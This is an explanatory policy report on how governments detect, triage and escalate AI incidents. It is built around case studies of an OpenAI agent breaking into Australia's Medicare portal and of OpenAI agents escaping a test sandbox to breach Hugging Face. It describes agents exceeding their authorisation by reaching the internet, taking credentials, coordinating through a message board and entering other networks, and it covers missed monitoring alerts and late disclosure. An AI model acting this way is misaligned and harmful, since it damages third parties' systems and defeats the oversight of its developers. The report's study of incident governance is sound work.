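# How governments receive, escalate and coordinate responses to AI incidents

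## How governments divide responsibility for AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm, or in which the system breaks limits that people set for it. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm and a program getting out of a test and into another company's computers. Some public body has to hear of the incident, judge how serious it is, tell the right colleagues and act. Few countries have a single office for this work, so it falls to cyber agencies, regulators, police forces, privacy authorities and, since 2023, government institutes that test AI models. Each works under its own laws and has its own idea of what counts as an incident.

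The division of responsibility began to matter much more in 2026, when AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as browsing or running code, to complete a task) broke out of testing environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, the public learned of these events only from independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government testers. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the reporting rules. Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breakout.

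### Trust and safety, in companies and in states

Online companies faced a version of this problem in the 1990s and came to call their answer "trust and safety". The auction site eBay was an early user of the phrase, which Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, trace to a 1999 press release about a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which tried to spot fraud before payment. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, ties the change to corporate pressure, arguing that as eBay grew from a startup into a public company, central control displaced the self-government that early internet enthusiasts had imagined.

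Trust and safety teams started by dealing with scams, spam and phishing. Today they also write a company's content rules and build the tools that enforce them, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a handbook chapter from the field's professional association. Much of their daily work is still handling a queue of reports. When a user reports a threatening message, someone judges whether the report is genuine and how urgent it is (triage). Dangerous or difficult cases go to a specialist or a manager (escalation). Someone then deletes the message, closes the account or calls the police.

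States do the same work as a company's trust and safety team, under other names. The company's team sits inside one hierarchy, applies one set of terms of service and can look at the data, while the state's work is spread across offices that different laws created for different purposes. Companies and states also need each other. In a chapter on law enforcement, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) notes that platform staff can see user data but cannot arrest anyone, question witnesses or run a judicial investigation. The police can do all of that but have neither the mission nor the means to run the platform. TSPA advises settling who calls whom well before a crisis. The division is similar for AI, where the developer has the logs and can stop the system, and the state has the power to enforce the law.

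### Whose incident is it?

The nearest thing to a common vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm follows, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system. Four kinds of harm count:

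- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The categories of harm are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, disinformation can count as a breach of fundamental rights, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. A "serious" incident involves harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A "disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

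An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category, along with standing risks such as a flaw in a system's design. But Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, so a law requiring companies to report "incidents" would cover much more under their definition than under the OECD's. It is hard to know how much more for AI, but in one hospital study they cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm.

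The OECD definition of an AI incident requires harm, so it excludes some cases in which an operator loses control of an AI agent. If an agent bypasses a control and moves through its operator's network for an hour without damaging anything, the event is at most a hazard. US agencies call this a "control incident", a term that covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent against its operator's limits or oversight. For comparing governments, it is simplest to use "AI incident" for both harm and broken limits, and "near miss" for an event that involved neither but could foreseeably have led to one.

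The US standards, signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents in their joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop, similarly distinguishes between AI as object and AI as subject. AI is the object when someone steals a model or poisons its training data, and the subject when it is the means or cause of harm, such as when a model helps a criminal build a weapon or deepens a user's delusion through flattery. NIST planned separate guidance for these two kinds of incident.

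An incident is a data breach only if someone gained access to personal information without permission. An agent that breaks into a clinic's database and copies patient records causes an AI incident, a cybersecurity incident and a data breach, and three offices may each expect a report. If the same agent breaks into a site that holds only public statistics, the privacy authority may have nothing to act on. Fischer and Presta note that most of the rogue attacks reported so far exposed no personal data. When a chatbot talks someone into self-harm, neither the cyber agency nor the privacy authority has an obvious reason to take the report.

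Whether an incident is labelled a security or a safety problem also affects how its details are handled. Engineers can often patch a security vulnerability, and publishing the details may help attackers. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Other developers can learn from these failures only if the details are shared. A cyber agency that keeps every AI report confidential by habit could therefore protect the victim but prevent other developers from learning from the incident.

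### The steps of an escalation path

An escalation path is the series of steps by which a report moves from the person who finds a problem to someone with power to act. The first step is detection, when somebody notices the problem. The next is notification, when they or someone else reports it to a receiving body, the first public body to get the report. In triage, an official there judges whether the report is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. Referral brings in other bodies that have a stake or a useful power. Officials then decide whether to order action, request it, warn people or do nothing. In follow-up, they check that the fix happened and pass on what they learned.

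Companies organise their own incident response differently from governments. NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten recommended practices for developers under the headings prepare, detect, respond, recover and report, and "Notify Government" is the ninth. The practices need not be followed in order, but a company that did so would contain the problem, investigate it and strengthen its defences before notifying any official.

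In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy medical supplies cheaply. The agent logs in to a supplier's ordering site through a test account with a guessable password, then cancels forty other customers' orders to free up stock for its own.

On Tuesday a hospital pharmacist notices that the dialysis fluid has not arrived and calls the supplier, who discovers the cancellations (detection). The supplier assumes it was hacked and reports this that evening through the national cyber agency's web form, which has no box for AI (notification). The duty officer marks the report as low priority because it involves one small firm, no stolen data and no ransom demand (triage). On Thursday the agent's developer reads the agent's logs, realises what happened and writes to the technology ministry's general inbox, adding that 300 other customers run the same version. Neither body has reason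 to act quickly, because the cyber agency knows only about the hospital and the ministry only about the 300 other agents.

On Friday morning, an analyst at the ministry happens to call the cyber agency about something else, and they find that two seemingly minor reports together describe a serious incident. The agency brings in the health department, which looks for other missing deliveries, and the privacy authority, because some orders included patients' names (referral). The cyber agency can give advice and the health department can find dialysis fluid elsewhere, but no law in this imaginary country lets either order the developer to stop the agents. The minister's office asks the developer to stop them, and it agrees on Friday night (decision). Over the next months, officials check that the developer has narrowed the agent's permissions, and they warn other suppliers about forgotten test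 accounts (follow-up).

The state took four days to respond to what the agent did in minutes, and the developer did not look at its logs for the first two. Better triage on Tuesday would have helped only a little, because no official yet knew the fact that changed the understanding of the incident.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how well triage rules work on real events. The researchers built a sequence of gates for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether earlier incidents share the same root, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert", which calls for sharing information or lending support, and three as "discard". The discarded incidents included an alleged ricin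 plot and a case in which a credible warning sign had led to nothing. The rules worked well on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, but less well on harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a severity scale that ends at 5, so an official who reviews reports one at a time would miss that together they rate 4 or 5. The researchers designed the gates themselves, so the exercise does not show how any particular government would have ruled, but any office that reviews reports separately will have the same difficulty with cumulative harm.

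### Who may receive a report, and what they can do with it

Powers vary from country to country. The usual pattern is roughly this:

| Receiving body | What it can usually do | Where its power usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-management agency | Coordinate ministries and local services, move supplies, warn the public | It cannot examine a model or direct its developer |
| Cyber agency | Analyse an intrusion, help the victim, warn other likely targets | It often advises without being able to order, and it has little to offer where nobody broke into anything |
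| Sector or financial regulator | Demand information from the firms it supervises, order changes, impose fines | It may not reach an AI developer outside its sector |
| Privacy authority | Investigate and penalise the mishandling of personal information | It needs personal information to be at stake |
| Police | Question witnesses, seize evidence, make arrests | They need a suspected crime |
| AI safety institute | Test models, explain failures, advise other offices | It cannot compel a developer to do anything |
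| Central AI office | Collect reports and coordinate; under some laws, investigate and fine | It does not command the police or the emergency services |

Some of these limits arise only when an AI system, rather than a person, causes the incident. The draft US National Cyber Incident Response Plan (CISA, 2024) has four lines of effort: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and affected entity response. Threat response normally means pursuing whoever is behind an attack, but there may be no such person if an AI agent acted on nobody's instructions. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta see no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

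Financial regulators probably have the most exact rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act governs computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds, as listed by Gomez and colleagues, include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, an effect in at least two member states and a cost above €100,000. Firms must also group incidents that share a root cause. Officials can check these numbers more quickly than they can judge whether an incident caused "serious harm". However, the rules apply to banks and insurers, so they would not cover a chatbot company that caused the same disruption in another sector.

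AI safety institutes may understand a failure better than any other office, yet have the least power over it. This is partly because governments wanted technical expertise fast and placed the institutes inside existing departments without new legal powers. Britain's belongs to the technology department, and its American counterpart to NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate. The institutes generally test models by agreement with developers. The October 2026 guidance, which the American centre wrote with NSA and CISA, is therefore entirely voluntary.

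There is also a case for an AI institute without enforcement powers, since developers might be less willing to show their models to a body that could fine them. In nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, people tended to trust a body that could not punish them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA for this reason. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the FAA can use them for enforcement only in exceptional cases. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a trusted operator does not guarantee reports. When NASA ran a similar system for the railways, 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their data, would take part as readily as airlines. An institute without enforcement powers also needs a quick way to reach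 a body that has them.

### Where governments differ

Governments can have one body receive incident reports, or several. With a single body, people reporting an incident don't have to work out which office is responsible for it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and routes each to the right agency. Having several bodies or programmes can bring in reports from more of the people who know something, and the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The risk is that no one has a complete picture. In mid-2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK's technology department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, even though some regulators collected some reports. A shared form would ease the problem.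 *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, and leaves each country to decide how to respond. But a shared form doesn't ensure that offices contact each other quickly, and in the invented case both could have filled it in correctly and still not spoken until Friday.

Governments also choose between mandatory and voluntary reporting. A legal duty to report needs a threshold, meaning the conditions that trigger the duty, and normally a deadline, which runs from a defined moment such as discovery. Such duties can work. Wei and Heim cite research on US data breaches which found that mandatory reports to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The same research found that companies read thresholds literally. Where state law exempted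 encrypted data, they did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. California and the EU already require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain serious events. Their thresholds mostly require harm, and voluntary systems usually cover near misses.

It is easier to require reports by law than to make them candid. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes making near-miss reports compulsory while piloting safe harbours, rules that protect those who report from some or all penalties for what they report. It is unclear whether the two would work together, since a developer that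 must report anyway may not see what the protection adds. The protection would probably matter for how early and how fully the developer reports.

Finally, governments must decide who may order action. If the body that receives reports can also give orders, it can act on them directly, but companies will have their lawyers review reports before sending them. If it cannot, the report has to reach someone who can, and the invented country had no such person. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report of one 2026 breach insufficient and opened an inquiry, according to Fischer and Presta. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create an AI regulator to oversee and enforce new duties on developers, including reporting incidents to government, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The US government has so far relied largely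 on developers' cooperation.

To compare real cases across such different arrangements, it helps to put the same questions to each:

- Who found the problem: the developer, the victim, a government tester or an outsider?
- Whom did they tell first, and was that office in a position to understand the report?
- What moved the report upward? It may have been a rule, an official's judgement, a journalist's call or luck.
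- Who had the power to act, and did they use it or merely ask?
- How long did each step take? A delay of two months before anyone noticed calls for better monitoring, while two months of silence after discovery calls for a deadline.

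## Australia: an OpenAI agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the federal agency that administers it, has a public website with statistics on Medicare spending. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of that site that are closed to the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

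As far as anyone has established, the agent saw no patient's records. The Australian government was alarmed instead by how long it took to find out about the intrusion. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after it happened, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later.

Outsiders can follow this escalation path unusually closely because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, builds a timeline from these messages.

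### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to answer research questions from published statistics. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to OpenAI, the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions that the company had not authorised (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

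The agent first tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, but failed. It then got into the Medicare portal. OpenAI says the model was still looking for the skin-medicine figures when it went through the site's source code. It also retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system), and wrote files to the server.

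Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar account in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that the agent had opened both public and non-public files, that officials did not believe it had seen personal information, and that they had no evidence of a wider compromise of the Services Australia network.

OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its public statement less than three weeks later said the model had retrieved some. The later version is probably right, since OpenAI had had more time to investigate and had no reason to make the incident sound worse. If so, the officials who first triaged the report lacked a fact that security staff normally treat as urgent, because an intruder with working credentials may be able to come back. The email also mentioned one small test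 file on the server, whereas Albanese spoke of "files" and said investigators were still looking into them.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained configuration details and operational logs through a public crime-mapping tool. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether outsiders should have been able to see them. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public already. OpenAI says its agents did not reach any individual's crime or medical records at any of the three. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described three other government systems as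 "potentially compromised". If OpenAI's account is right, that description was too strong for at least the Institute.

### From the intrusion to the announcement

The agent entered the portal at around four or five in the morning on Friday 19 June, Australian time. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August.

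OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, using an address the agency provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff found the email at 2.12pm on Friday, during what the tabled documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Thursday's sweep should have found it, so presumably either nobody did one that day or whoever did it missed the email.

After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's security team began testing whether the flaw was real, and its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives a first warning. Staff had also started strengthening the system's defences, and analysts in the agency's 24-hour operations centre worked on the problem overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses). The agency then reported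 it to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency.

Gallagher learned of the incident at the end of that week, and Albanese and his office learned of it over the weekend. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute, which might have been expected to hear early, also learned of it only nine days after OpenAI's email. The public heard on Thursday 24 September.

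| Stage | Dates in Australia | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows, the government does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| The email waits in the inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1 day (35.5 hours) |
| Services Australia checks the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| ASD knows, the cyber coordinator does not | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |
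| The centre of government knows, the public does not | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

The total is 97 days. The boundary between the first two stages is a little uncertain, because OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August but may have spotted it some days earlier, in which case it held the information for more than 29 days.

More than half the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who sees the main lesson as how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident. Sharma adds that if one of the best-resourced AI companies cannot see its own agent interfering with someone else's system as it happens, other organisations that use agents should assume they can't either, unless they monitor specifically for it.

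Many reports say that the agent got in on 18 June and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government. Both figures come from the time difference between Australia and California. The agent got in early on the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Albanese used the Californian date. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny, counts 84 days from 18 June to 10 September. But 10 September is the Australian date of OpenAI's email, which was sent on the morning of 9 September in California. In either time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. A one-day error hardly matters in a delay of about three months, but it would matter a great deal under a law that gave developers 24 or 72 hours to report.

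### Nine days inside government

Under the intended process, a federal agency with a compromised system reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the part of ASD that analyses intrusions and helps victims. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, supported by the National Office of Cyber Security, handles the non-technical response, including which other agencies to inform and what to tell the public. The AI Safety Institute contributes expertise on how advanced models behave. A national crisis framework sits above these arrangements and assigns a lead agency to each type of hazard.

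In September the report stalled at two points on this route, the first of them Services Australia. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the inbox for vulnerabilities, and staff handled it as one. They set out to check whether the flaw existed, and McDonald's warning to colleagues on the Monday was about "a potential vulnerability". But the email also said that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw and read internal files. That was a report of a breach, which warranted a call to ASD on the Friday afternoon whether or not the testers could reproduce the flaw.

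The staff had some reason to be cautious. A public inbox must attract many mistaken and fraudulent reports, and an unexpected email from someone claiming to be OpenAI's security team could easily be a hoax. But the quickest way to check was to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny cites Guardian reporting that Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the offer and about three days after the Prime Minister's office had heard.

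The second delay was between ASD, which had the report on 15 September, and the coordinator, who heard four days later. If Albanese's account and the tabled documents are both right, the responsible minister knew slightly before the coordinator did.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) investigated these delays in a rapid review that Albanese ordered in September. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks, which officials designed and tested them for, but not for identifying novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its implications for policy, regulation and strategy early on. This is believable, because the Medicare case looked minor by the usual measures of a cyber incident (stolen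 personal data, disrupted services, an intruder still in the network). It was important because an AI agent had broken in, and a procedure that ranks incidents by damage does not take that into account.

Novelty is a good explanation for why nobody called the AI Safety Institute, but a poor one for the unread email or the twelve days without a call to OpenAI, since both would have been mistakes even if the intruder had been an ordinary criminal. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review name Services Australia, ASD, the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute as collaborators, so the agencies that handled the report helped to assess how the government had handled it.

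### Whether OpenAI had to report

None of Australia's main reporting laws appears to have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. They work roughly like this:

- The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives whoever is responsible for a critical asset, such as a power network, 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly disrupts it and 72 hours to report a less severe one.
- The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires larger businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours.
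- The Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the Information Commissioner and the people affected when a breach of personal information that it holds is likely to cause them serious harm.

OpenAI was not responsible for the portal and had paid no ransom, and the agent is not known to have reached any personal information. The credentials might count as personal information, since a login can identify its user, but the duty would then have fallen first on Services Australia, which held them.

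All three laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident or pays the ransom. In this case the victim didn't know that anything had happened, and only OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, did. Lawmakers don't expect hackers to report themselves, but an AI developer can discover weeks later that its agent has hacked someone, and may be willing to report it.

A law requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours would have brought OpenAI's report forward from 10 September to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because the clock would have started only when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. It would also have done little to shorten the nine days inside government unless the law also specified where to send the report, because an email sent to the same inbox in August could have sat there just as long.

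It was also unclear which offence the government should investigate. On 24 September Albanese said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the access and learned of it only in August.

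According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review also recommends work on a different kind of offence, known as "failure to prevent". Such an offence, which Australia already has for foreign bribery, makes a company liable for not stopping a wrong, so prosecutors need not prove that its managers wanted it to happen. The usual defence is that the company had adequate precautions. For AI agents, a court would have to decide what counts as adequate when developers cannot fully predict what a model will do.

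### The criticism and the apology

Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to make contact, that an email to a public mailbox was unacceptable, and that he had said so to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, had met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

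In OpenAI's short first public response, a spokesperson said that the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI published a fuller apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. The company said that it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

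Delaying the report achieved little in this case. After about four weeks, Services Australia received five paragraphs, which OpenAI later said were wrong about the credentials. Waiting makes some sense, because an early report may be wrong and send officials after the wrong problem. But an email in mid-August saying "our model got into your server and we are still finding out what it took" would have been more useful, even with half the detail.

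OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which Altman had declined to attend. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and keep them updated, and said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

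Kwon also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". That description makes the long failure to notice them harder to excuse, though Kwon may have meant it as reassurance.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". PM&C notes that Anthropic has disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

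The government's tone softened once the two sides were talking. By 29 September, Albanese was describing OpenAI as very constructive and open since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). PM&C reached the same judgement in its review but found the timing and method of the first notification inadequate.

The government had also been slow to tell the public, though by days rather than months. According to the tabled messages, its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. On 24 September, a journalist asked whether Albanese had held back the news to speak to Altman first. Albanese answered that the government had been establishing the facts, which is close to the reason OpenAI gave for its own delay. The government took five days to do so after the news reached the Prime Minister's office,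 compared with at least 29 for OpenAI.

### The review and the planned law

Australia was already preparing AI rules when the breach came to light. Albanese had announced a new AI office and national AI standards on 15 July (Braddish and Maher, 2026, *News and politics*). Nobody yet knew that the agent had entered and left the Medicare portal almost four weeks earlier.

The announcement on 24 September started several inquiries. Albanese created a taskforce under PM&C for the rapid review and referred the incident to the parliamentary committee on AI that later questioned Kwon. The review's terms of reference covered the duties of AI companies, reporting thresholds and channels, escalation paths between agencies, and whether existing offences and penalties are strong enough to deter such incidents.

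On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the findings at first, but PM&C's full review is now public. PM&C argues that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and expects more incidents. It wants technical agencies to share information faster with the coordinator. It also advises every agency that leads on a type of crisis to reconsider its plans, because AI will change the likelihood and severity of cyber attacks and other hazards. For the government's own systems, it recommends retiring old technology, putting fewer systems on the internet, and using AI for defence.

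The third recommendation bears most directly on OpenAI's conduct. It asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents that involve agents. By accepting it, the government committed only to considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

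The first two recommendations concern cooperation. PM&C wants the government to exchange staff with frontier developers, work with the local taskforce that OpenAI has promised to set up, and encourage the companies to base research and safety work in Australia. It presents the last of these as a way to gain leverage, reasoning that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models do. The companies could also gain leverage, because a government that is courting a company's investment, as Pearlman says Australia's is, may hesitate to punish that company for a late report. PM&C does say that regulation should bring "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct", and legal duties would make the relationship depend less on goodwill.

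Those duties now seem likely, and the planned AI regulator would enforce them. At another *Press conference*, after a meeting of federal and state leaders, Prime Minister Albanese said that the federal parliament would legislate national AI laws early in 2027, with the states helping to shape them. The states have a direct interest because two of the four bodies in OpenAI's account, the crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, are state agencies. The federal review dealt with federal arrangements.

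The reporting threshold will probably be the hardest part to write. If developers had to report only incidents that cause harm, OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that it did not need to report the Medicare intrusion, which exposed no patient records and interrupted no service. If they had to report all misaligned behaviour, a company that reviews billions of runs could send a regulator more reports than it could read. A narrower trigger, such as any unauthorised entry by an agent into a system outside the developer's control, would have covered this case with little dispute. But it would miss misbehaviour that stays inside the company, which may give earlier warning.

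In the meantime, Australia depends on what the companies choose to look for and disclose. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in parts of its research, expanded its monitoring, and started checking its agents' past test runs, going back to November 2025. The government may therefore hear about older intrusions before any law requires OpenAI to report them.

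## California: the Hugging Face breach and the state reporting law

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it was already investigating a larger one. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's SB 53, in force since 1 January, is the first American law that requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. State officials concluded that the law did not cover the breach.

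### The breach

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It keeps the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no open route to the internet. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

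According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got onto the public internet on 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. There they found access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these keys, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get deep into the company's network. They ran code on 41 of its production workers (the server processes that handle datasets), collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the breach, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

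Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tools flagged a separate problem: agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)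 notes that a week passed between the breach and OpenAI's discovery of it.

Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before the company responsible did, the reverse of what happened in Australia. It is less clear when officials learned of it. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### Warnings that went nowhere

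OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On 12 May one of them could not find a file it needed for a task, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the breach:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
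- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had brought the service down, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

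Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Responders had already identified the board on 27 June. The report had reached someone in the company who could assess it but went no further, much as OpenAI's email later stalled at Services Australia.

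OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' reasoning and actions as they work. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may well be true, but in June an alarm went off and the people who answered it let the test continue. Another change addresses this more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

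### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

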